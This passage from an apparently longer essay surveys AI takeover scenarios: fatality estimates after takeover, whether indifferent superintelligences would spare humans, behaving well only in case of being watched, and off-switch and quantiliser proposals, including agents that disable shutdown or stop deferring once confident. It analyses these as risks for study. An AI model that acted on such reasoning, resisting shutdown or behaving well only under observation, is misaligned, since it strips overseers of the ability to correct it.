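The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied below the post that the argument should be quantified. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by saving time. Building industry as fast as possible would ruin the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, and a month is one part in 60 billion of that. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against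 people would decide what happened to them. Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

In terms of the earlier inequality, *b* > *k* + λ*h*, Christiano argues that the AI's gain *b* is so small that even a tiny λ would protect people, though a λ of exactly zero would not.

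In reply, Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it. He could spend $77 on far more than 3 billion different things, and he would run out of money before he reached that many. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large Solar System to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

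This shows that needing little from a powerful agent isn't enough to protect anyone, but it doesn't show that λ would be zero. A billionaire who refuses a stranger $77 would probably give it to his mother, and humanity would be more like a superintelligence's parent than a stranger to it. Christiano thinks there are many ways to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created you, and that most minds probably don't have very simple and coherent preferences. An AI trained on human writing seems especially likely to pick up some concern for people.

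Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he doesn't find this comforting. People who want to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals suffering, and an AI that valued humans in the same way might replace them with something it liked better. People's treatment of dogs makes this worry more plausible. People spend huge sums on dogs every year, yet have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

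An AI that cared only slightly about humans might keep them alive in whatever way used the fewest resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Keeping people in a shelter would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. An AI could therefore keep everyone alive even if it destroyed the environment, for example by boiling the oceans.

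Sparing humans could be a much larger sacrifice for an impatient AI. If it values everything 5 per cent less for each year it has to wait, it loses about 0.4 per cent of what it wants from a month's delay, which is 4 million times as much as a billionth. The sacrifice could also be larger for an AI that wanted the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the physical limit on a computer's speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is locked in its mass, and that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. An AI that left the Sun intact would therefore give up nearly everything nearby. But the Sun is only one of about 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, so a patient AI with slight concern for people could spare it too.

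### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take power, and puts the probability of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He counts some things besides ordinary killing as death, such as turning people into entirely different people without their informed consent, but not uploading people who agree to it.

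| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% of people on average |
| A motive to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people on average |

The largest figure depends mainly on whether the AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive, either their own or one that other agents gave them. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that they would. He gives a 20 per cent chance that this motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or never acted on such a minor aim. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 68 per cent. The chance that people survive the expansion is somewhat higher, because the AIs might care a lot or might not want to expand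 quickly.

A reader who accepted Greenblatt's reasoning replied that the chance of even slight concern was only 10 to 15 per cent. At 12.5 per cent, the same calculation gives 10 per cent instead of 68. The reader argued that only very successful training would make an AI care about people in a way that survives extreme optimisation, and that such training would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a good argument about AIs that seize power, since the seizure is evidence that something went badly wrong. It is weaker when people hand over control, because they might hand it to a system whose training had gone fairly well.

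A handover would also remove some of the reasons a takeover might kill people. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, and considers conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die. An AI at war with other AIs might need to grab resources or build industry a few days faster than its rivals, and a fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to control them. A single superintelligence with secure control would have neither problem. Greenblatt's figures for extinction from causes other than the takeover itself add up to about 19 per cent. They assume AIs that act egregiously against their developers' intentions, so they don't estimate the risk of a handover, but they suggest that a peaceful transfer wouldn't remove most of the danger from such AIs.

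All of these estimates are consistent with the sixth premise for a completely indifferent AI. Greenblatt writes that if AIs with effectively all the power had no motive of any kind to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how likely complete indifference is.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

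Trade could protect people from a superintelligence that didn't care about them, if they had something to sell it. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, a principle called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that want hot dogs and buns.

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
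|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To have 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To have 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 buns in the time it takes to make one. If Sylvania trades 15 hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns, Freedonia gets hot dogs and Sylvania gets buns for less work time than each would need to make them itself. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that was better than people at every task could still gain by leaving some tasks to them.

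The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It compares ways of using Sylvania's workers but leaves out whether Freedonia would be better off taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky's examples are horses, which people stopped feeding when a horse's work was no longer worth its hay, and Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

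A superintelligence would pay a person no more than it would cost to get the same work done another way. Suppose an artificial worker runs on 20 watts and does ten times as much as a person. The person's work is then worth 2 watts. If people specialized in whatever they were least bad at, following Ricardo's principle, they might find a task they did as well as the artificial worker. Their work would then be worth 20 watts, which is only a fifth of the energy a human body uses, before counting the land and sunlight needed to grow its food. Both sides would gain from trade as long as people were there, but the superintelligence would gain more by taking the energy that kept them alive.

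People who owned land or power stations could live on rent instead of wages, but only if the superintelligence had some other reason to respect their property. Soares writes that a capable enough AI would take people apart as soon as it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to control people but still need their work or fear their resistance. A more powerful system that neither needed people's work nor feared their resistance would have little reason to enslave them, but it would also have little to lose by taking the resources they live on.

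### Giving AI systems legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, hope to make peace profitable while people still have something to offer. They argue that today's law puts humans and human-level AIs with different goals in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by attacking even though both would be better off at peace. An AI company can switch off or reprogram an AI that doesn't do what it wants, so the AI has reason to strike first, and people have reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein use these illustrative payoffs:

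| | AI attacks | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans do nothing** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. A treaty wouldn't help, because a side that had lost everything couldn't sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 exchanges are worth more than an attack, which would end the trade.

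If an AI discounts later payoffs heavily enough, no number of exchanges would make trade worth more than attacking, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general just mean that more exchanges were needed. With a discount factor γ, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the total never passes 3,000. Gains that grew over time would raise the total, and Salib and Goldstein do expect trade to create enormous wealth in the long run, but an impatient AI might still prefer to attack.

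They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases both sides could do useful work, and neither could easily manufacture a replacement for the other.

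The proposal fails if humans transfer all control. In the table, an attack is risky because the other side may attack too, but people who had ceded control couldn't attack. The superintelligence could take their property without a fight and have machines do their work. The courts would enforce people's contracts only as long as the superintelligence let them. Salib and Goldstein concede that neither side can credibly promise not to capture the courts, and that if human labour lost its value, AIs would again do best by seizing people's resources.

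In a footnote, they suggest that people might prolong the peace with a system that would automatically destroy resources AIs wanted if AIs ever took over. Bales similarly notes that people with sufficiently destructive weapons might deter AIs from taking Earth. Either arrangement could work, but people would keep a good deal of control because they could still destroy what the AIs wanted. So legal rights are a way for humans and AIs to live together while both have power, but they don't make it safe for humans to give up their power.

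### Good behaviour in case someone is watching

An indifferent superintelligence might spare humans because it suspected that the handover of control was a test, since its developers would have tested it in staged situations many times before. That doubt would protect people only until the superintelligence had checked whether the handover was real, which might not take long.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that can't rule out that it is living in a computer simulation. If it thinks the simulators may reward some kinds of behaviour, it has a reason to behave that way, even if there are no simulators. No amount of power over its surroundings would remove this doubt, because the surroundings might be part of the test.

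Low cost makes this reason stronger than it sounds. Let *c* be the share of its resources that the AI would give up by sparing people, *p* the probability that someone will reward it for sparing them, *q* the probability that someone will reward it for the opposite, and *G* the size of either reward as a share of those resources. Sparing people pays if

$$(p-q)\,G > c$$

Suppose that *c* is one in 2.2 billion, *p* is one in a million and *G* is a thousandth. If *q* is zero, the expected reward is about twice *c*. If *q* is as large as *p*, the AI has no reason to spare anyone. The AI would know almost nothing about the simulators. They might be testing whether it is kind to weaker beings, but they might instead want to see how efficiently it pursues its goal, or care more about how it treats insects than how it treats people. The reward also has to be something the AI wants. An AI that wanted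 real paperclips would care little about what happened in a simulation, unless it expected the simulators to make paperclips outside it.

Christiano suggests that the simulators might be people in worlds where humans kept control of AI. They could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and give resources to those that behaved kindly. An AI that really had defeated humanity couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the simulated ones. People might willingly devote more than a billionth of a universe to such a scheme if it meant that humans elsewhere survived. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because the two sides never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Greenblatt's reader doubts that it would help much, since humanity may have succeeded in too few worlds for the people there to have much to offer.

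A superintelligence in full control of the Solar System might also meet powerful aliens and depend on their goodwill. Soares grants that an AI might plausibly save records of people's brains to sell to aliens, but this would not give it a reason to keep the people alive. Depending on the aliens' goodwill would also protect humans only if the aliens wanted humans in particular. Greenblatt's reader points out that kind aliens might be just as content with a trillion happy beings of some other sort.

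Caution gives a superintelligence some reason not to destroy people casually, and that reason could matter because the superintelligence would gain so little from destroying them. But caution is a poor safeguard because it depends on what the superintelligence believes about beings nobody has met, and people couldn't check or correct its beliefs after a handover.

### Survival without control

Suppose one of these reasons works, and the superintelligence leaves people healthy, comfortable and free to run their own affairs on Earth while it builds a civilisation across the galaxy. Bales discusses a case like this and distinguishes three ways AI could disempower humanity. Domination means AI has illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives. Disenfranchisement means they have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation. In the comfortable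 case nobody is incapacitated, but humanity is largely disenfranchised, because nearly everything that happens is outside its influence.

Whether people would be dominated is less clear. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, since they have agreed to it and it serves their interests. People who voluntarily ceded control to a superintelligence would also have agreed, but they couldn't leave its domain the way players can leave a team, and their grandchildren would live under it without having agreed. On one view Bales mentions, a power dominates people if it could ignore their interests, even if it never does. A superintelligence that nobody can overrule could ignore people's interests, however kindly it behaves.

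Bales leaves it partly open whether the comfortable case counts as disempowerment, because people could still create a flourishing civilisation. Exclusion, as defined at the outset, requires more than the loss of control. People who governed themselves on Earth would still influence what happened to them, as they do in Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, so the comfortable case is not exclusion in the sense that matters most to daily life. People in a well-kept human zoo might be equally healthy, but if their keeper decided where they lived and whether they had children, their wishes would not count and their interests would be excluded.

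The comfortable case, in which humans keep one planet, looks worse on an impersonal view, which judges a choice by the value of the whole future. If humanity might otherwise have filled thousands of galaxies with good lives, keeping one planet means losing almost all of that value. Greenblatt thinks that AI takeover would probably make the future much less good even if nobody died. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, also regards permanent disempowerment as immensely important morally. On a person-affecting view, the loss is much smaller, because the people who would have lived in those galaxies don't exist. Most people alive today would mind losing their home or their children far more than losing the chance to settle other galaxies.

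How much is lost also depends on whether the superintelligence fills the rest of the universe with happy artificial minds or with paperclips. Bales adds that once artificial minds with moral claims of their own outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence. That doesn't mean people who are still deciding whether to create those minds should see that outcome as desirable.

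## How much must be settled before control passes

People still deciding whether to hand over control can also decide how much to settle first. Tegmark sets a very high standard by asking for a rigorous answer to how people should strive to shape the future of the universe. He writes that programming a self-driving car requires solving the trolley problem of whom to hit in an accident, and that programming a friendly AI similarly requires capturing the meaning of life.

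People can use a machine without a rigorous theory of what it should do in every case if they can correct it. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, although philosophers still disagree about the trolley problem. The dilemma rarely comes up if a car brakes early enough, and engineers can change the software after a crash. People couldn't correct a superintelligence after a handover, so Tegmark's standard is more reasonable for a superintelligence than for a car.

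Human interests could be protected without a rigorous answer about ultimate goals. A superintelligence whose goal was to let people on Earth govern themselves might be quite wrong about the purpose of the universe and still exclude nobody. Having a rigorous answer also wouldn't guarantee that human interests were included. If that answer were total utilitarianism, it could favour replacing people with happier artificial minds. Even an answer that favoured people would protect them only if the superintelligence adopted it and kept it.

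People could settle several things other than the purpose of the future. Each option requires different knowledge and goes wrong in a different way.

| What people settle | What they must know beforehand | What happens if they are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| The goal itself | What makes a future good, and how to state it | The superintelligence pursues the mistake for ever |
| A procedure for finding the goal | Whose wishes count, and how to idealise and combine them | The procedure reaches a goal that people would reject |
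| A way to correct the machine | Whether each plan the machine proposes is good | They approve bad plans or block good ones, and the machine may stop asking |
| A limit on optimisation | What ordinary, fairly safe behaviour looks like | Disasters happen more often than they expected |

### Settling the goal

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), another essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines how narrow a target a really good future is. It measures a future's value with gambles. A future has a value of 0.3, for example, if it is as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. A "mostly-great" future has a value above 0.5.

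Forethought argues that even a "common-sense utopia", which most people would expect to pass this test easily, might lose most of its possible value through a single mistake that its inhabitants never notice. In this future, a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Nature flourishes, and animals hardly suffer. But the people might own conscious digital minds as property, for instance. If they instead gave those minds full voting rights, the minds could soon outnumber them and control nearly everything, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a special way. Often no choice is safe under every reasonable moral view.

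Forethought models this fragility by treating the value of the future as a product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1:

$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times \cdots \times x_N, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V] = 2^{-N}$$

When a future's value is the product of several factors, one low factor is enough to make that value low. The six scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. The best feasible future has a value of about 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that.

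Assuming that the factors are independent makes the target look narrower. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds is probably more careful about other moral questions too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth about 0.17, and about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. Forethought's figures also leave out any serious effort to bring about the best outcomes, and such an effort might improve the odds considerably.

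The essay's second argument doesn't depend on this model. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Putting an upper limit on value doesn't necessarily make a mostly-great future easier to reach. If a theory applies the limit to good and bad things separately, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars can miss the mostly-great threshold because of one star's worth of bad things. Forethought finds only a narrow class of theories on which a mostly-great future is easy to reach, and some of those may favour extinction, because they allow a small chance of a terrible future to outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

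A critic can object that the product model is too optimistic because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so no future in the model is worse than extinction. If one factor, the treatment of digital minds, could instead range from −1 to 1, a future that scored 0.9 on the other four factors and −0.9 on this one would have a value of −0.59. Higher scores on the other factors would make that future worse, since a larger and more stable civilisation can mistreat more minds for longer.

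Forethought considers futures of negative value when it discusses moral uncertainty. It compares a cautious option, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, and an ambitious one, with a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The ambitious option comes out far worse than extinction under one way of averaging three moral theories, and much better than the cautious one under another. People unsure which theory is right would therefore have to settle how to weigh the theories before they could settle the goal.

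Avoiding exclusion is easier than reaching a near-best future. The inhabitants of a common-sense utopia are alive, free and well provided for. Few of them would feel excluded, though on an impersonal view their world might have only a small fraction of the value it could have had. To protect people in the ordinary sense, a goal would have to secure their survival, freedom and adequate means. That requires much less than the correct theory of value, but the goal would still have to include everything that people can't live without.

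### If people never agree

A rigorous answer may be unattainable because people will always disagree about what matters. Many moral traditions already regard the present world as a catastrophe, for incompatible reasons. As Forethought points out, opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year, while many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith. Better information might not end these disputes, since the two sides often agree on the facts.

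In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values don't define a single, fixed target for AI. Values differ between groups, conflict within individuals and change over time. AI systems may also change the values by which people judge them, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, years of relying on AI advice might lead people to approve a handover of control they would once have refused, and it would be hard to tell whether they had learned something or merely got used to relying on AI.

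People who never agree about purposes can still agree on limits. Catholics, Muslims and atheists can live under one constitution that forbids them to kill or enslave one another and otherwise leaves them alone. People could try to give a superintelligence a goal of this kind. But a constitution lasts partly because judges reinterpret it and voters amend it. If an incorruptible and all-powerful guardian had been enforcing the first constitutions as written, it might still be protecting slavery. A permanent settlement needs some way to improve, which is the main reason for settling a procedure.

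### Settling a procedure

Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. People give an AI a procedure for working out what to aim at, instead of the aim itself. The best-known example comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition", or what he would choose if he knew the facts, is for box B. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole, in roughly these steps:

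1. The AI predicts what each person would want if they knew more, as in the case of the boxes.
2. It predicts what they would want if they could think faster. Someone with a complicated plan for getting a banana might find a much simpler one after another week's thought.
3. It predicts what they would want if they were more like the people they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. Killing Steve is then not part of Fred's volition.
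4. It allows for the way people would influence one another as they matured together, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
5. It acts where the resulting wishes agree, and leaves options open where they diverge.
6. It applies people's wishes to the procedure too, including which of their desires they want it to count. If they would prefer a different procedure, or no such AI at all, it replaces itself or shuts down.

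Yudkowsky names three things that make a volition harder to act on. "Spread" is unpredictability. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. He thinks a distant volition should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. If people's unimaginably wise future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, that's a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes but not to fill everyone's life with them. While finishing the paper, he decided that such rules shouldn't necessarily be part of the starting procedure, because a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove by compromise.

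If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, a young AI of this kind should leave the problem, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. This safeguard works only while programmers can intervene, so even this proposal begins with a period in which people keep control.

Yudkowsky's procedure leaves open whose wishes count. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, counts all living people equally. The procedure would include animals or the dead if those people would want that after thinking it over, but including animals from the start might produce a world that humans would hate. A comment on the page lists other possibilities, such as counting everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their present influence. It adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of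 nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator. They might therefore fight over the weights, even though the procedure is meant to prevent a fight over the future.

How far to idealise people is also unsettled. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different end points, and that each would look correct by its own standards. The procedure could then correct the programmers' mistakes about what is good, but not all of their mistakes about how to extrapolate. For example, if the programmers gave too little weight to people's attachment to their families, the extrapolated people who judged the procedure might not miss those attachments.

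When wishes conflict, the procedure doesn't simply follow the majority. A strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. One way to combine conflicting wishes is to simulate a negotiation, but the result depends on what happens if the negotiators fail to agree. Suppose the fallback is to make a randomly chosen person dictator. One per cent of people would create a hell 100 times as bad as everyone else's heaven is good. Everyone else can then expect

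$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

from the fallback. They would be slightly better off with nothing at all, so the 1 per cent could demand almost everything in return for not carrying out their plan. Arbital credits this point to Thomas Cederborg and treats it as a decisive reason not to use that fallback.

Arbital also considers the possibility that 90 per cent of people, however wise they became, would happily own conscious artificial slaves. It suggests letting the people who built the AI approve or reject the result, using their own extrapolated wishes. If they reject it, the AI runs the procedure again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others given the chance. If they reject that too, it shuts down. This gives the builders a veto over what the rest of humanity would want, which is hard to reconcile with treating everyone equally.

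It is also unclear whether anyone should look at the result before the AI acts on it. Arbital suggests that if ancient Greeks had built such a machine and looked at the future it proposed, they might have cancelled it because it had too few glorious deaths in battle. But if they hadn't looked, a programming error might have turned the world into paperclips. Arbital suggests that one person could see the result and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

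Großmann objects that proposals for a fair process only move the problem from finding the right values to defining the process. This is true, but moving the problem can make it easier. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it. Similarly, people who disagree about the good life might agree that nobody's wishes should depend on a factual mistake. They would still have to define "knew more" and "wished to be" precisely enough for a machine, which is not obviously easier than settling the meaning of life. Arbital describes the whole scheme as far too hard for a first superintelligence and recommends building a more limited system first.

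### Keeping the machine uncertain

A third approach is to leave the machine uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same situation as a game in which nature chooses the plan's value and only the human knows it.

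Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Its three options have these expected values:

- **Acting at once:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- **Switching itself off:** 0.
- **Deferring to the human:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because an informed human approves the good plan and stops the bad one.

Deferring is best because the human's answer contains information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is true in general for a human who always decides correctly. If *U* is the value of the plan, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

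$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\big\}$$

In the example, the two terms are 8 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

The result depends on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The toddler shouldn't have an off switch, because the car knows better what to do. In the earlier example, if the human answers wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*, so *e* must be below one third for deferring to be worth more than acting. That limit becomes much lower as the robot grows more confident.

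| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which deferring is still better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A superintelligence would probably become very confident about what people want, while people would find its plans harder and harder to judge. Both changes would give it less reason to defer to people. This would be harmless if its confidence were justified, but a machine that systematically misunderstood people could become just as confident, and it would stop listening when people most needed to correct it.

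Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the robot may misread a human who makes no mistakes. In one of his examples, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. With a 2 per cent chance of mishearing yes as no or no as yes, asking is worth only 39.7, so Rob books the hotel without asking.

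Neth's other objection is that an AI may not value information at all. The proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Many people give extra weight to the worst outcome, and they might want an AI that does the same. Such an agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20, and the human judges it wrongly one time in five. Deferring then has an expected value of 2, so an ordinary maximiser would ask. A more cautious agent might start from the worst outcome and weight each improvement on it by the square of its probability:

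$$-20 + 0.9^2 \times 20 + 0.4^2 \times 10 = -2.2$$

This agent would switch itself off instead of asking. That is wasteful but fairly safe, unless the agent is running a hospital.

The assumption about correct updating is also doubtful. Updating perfectly on new evidence is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that understood its own hardware would know that it might update incorrectly. Neth has shown that any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. This rules out a guarantee that the machine would always accept such information, though it doesn't show that those situations would be common. Neth also notes that the model omits how being asked affects the human. A machine that can influence people's preferences might make those preferences easier to satisfy, and people would then approve its plans for the wrong reason.

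### Whether a correctable system has control

A system that people can overrule hasn't been given control in Tegmark's sense. If the system always defers to people, they keep control and can leave the purpose of the future undecided. But they must still judge its proposals, and their right to refuse gives them little control if they can no longer tell a good plan from a bad one.

The robot in the off-switch game is a less clear case, because it can disable the switch and leaves it alone only while deferring is worth more than disabling it. *The shutdown problem* calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to. The game-playing AI MuZero is shutdownable because it couldn't prevent people from shutting it down and presumably doesn't know that they can. A powerful agent might know about its off switch and be able to disable it, so whether it shut down would depend on its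 goals as well as people's wishes.

People who rely on such an agent's deference can correct the agent only until it decides that it knows better. If nobody could reverse that decision, the agent would in effect choose when the handover happened. To prevent this, people would need a switch that the agent can't disable, or a reason for it to defer that doesn't weaken as it learns. Uncertainty is still useful before a handover, while people can study and repair the agent, but it doesn't establish what they must settle first.

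### Limiting the optimisation

People might also accept an imperfect goal and limit how hard the machine pursues it. The theorems about incomplete goals concern agents that choose the highest-scoring outcome they can reach, or something close to it. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of agent, the quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans competent people would produce, ranks those plans by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

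Suppose a city's planners are equally likely to produce any of 1,000 plans. Of these, 999 are sound, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the machine ranks them correctly. The other plan would be a disaster, but a flaw in the goal gives it the highest score.

| How the machine chooses | Average value when the plan is sound | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 plans | 50 | 0.1% |
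| At random from the top 10% | 95 | 1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 99.5 | 10% |
| The highest-scoring plan | Never chooses a sound plan | 100% |

A quantiliser can make any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any kind of harm *c* that is never negative, this gives the guarantee

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

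The guarantee is attractive because it applies even to harms that nobody has thought of, so people don't have to know what the goal omits. But they do have to know that disasters are very rare in the base distribution. This is much easier to check for traffic plans than for plans to run the world, because there is no record of what competent people do with that much control.

A quantiliser also gives up the best plans, including any that a human planner would never think of. If people wanted a superintelligence to cure diseases that no doctor could, imitating the top tenth of doctors might not be enough. A broader base distribution could include new cures, but probably also plans that would cause new kinds of disaster.

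Small risks also add up. Over 100 independent decisions, a planner that draws at random from the 1,000 plans has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one disaster, while a quantiliser that draws from the top tenth has a 63 per cent chance. Treating the whole series as one decision would avoid this, but then the machine would need a base distribution over entire histories. The limit also has to stay in place, but an owner under pressure from rivals would be tempted to reduce *q*, and one of the highest-scoring plans might be to build a second machine without a limit. Quantilisation is therefore better suited to a bounded task that people can stop than to permanent control.

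### Postponing the question

People could instead keep control and take much longer to decide what to do with it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of destroying itself is low and stays low. It could then begin a "long reflection", in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. MacAskill discussed the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), mainly as an ideal that the world could try to approximate.

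*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a broader aim called "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia the risk of extinction or permanent disaster is probably very low, many moral outlooks can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. It could take the form of the long reflection, or perhaps of a world of independent societies that try different ways of living and learn from one another. MacAskill thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to one vision today would be a great mistake.

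MacAskill's and Tegmark's views both imply that people shouldn't make an irreversible choice about the future while they know so little. But Tegmark's standard requires people to know their ultimate goals, while MacAskill's viatopia requires them to know only which conditions let them work out those goals and change course. Those conditions are more familiar, because free speech, fair elections and peaceful trade already help societies correct their mistakes. They also let people keep debating without ever reaching one answer.

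A long reflection would be stable only if nobody could end it alone. One company that launched an uncontrollable superintelligence could settle the question for everyone else. A state that sent spacecraft to claim other stars might do the same. Forethought points out that the first settlers may take nearly all the resources that will ever be available, and that later arrivals may be unable to dislodge them. Preventing such moves would require strong and lasting enforcement, and the enforcers could be tempted to keep their power. People would also have to agree on how the reflection ends, or one group might declare that it had found the answer while others were still arguing.

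Viatopia needs a balance between freedom and central control that may be harder to maintain than a simple ban. If societies are free to go their own ways, one of them may build something dangerous, but a central authority that inspects every laboratory closely enough to prevent that may also be able to silence unpopular moral views. Forethought warns that a society could become so anxious about moral error that it became overbearing and stifled the openness it needed. People's ability to reflect could also deteriorate without any coup or accident, for example if everyone relied on AI advisers that steered them towards the same opinions. So a stable viatopia would need independent advisers and a real chance for minorities to persuade the majority, as well as low risk. It would also have to justify the delay to people who might die waiting for better medicine.

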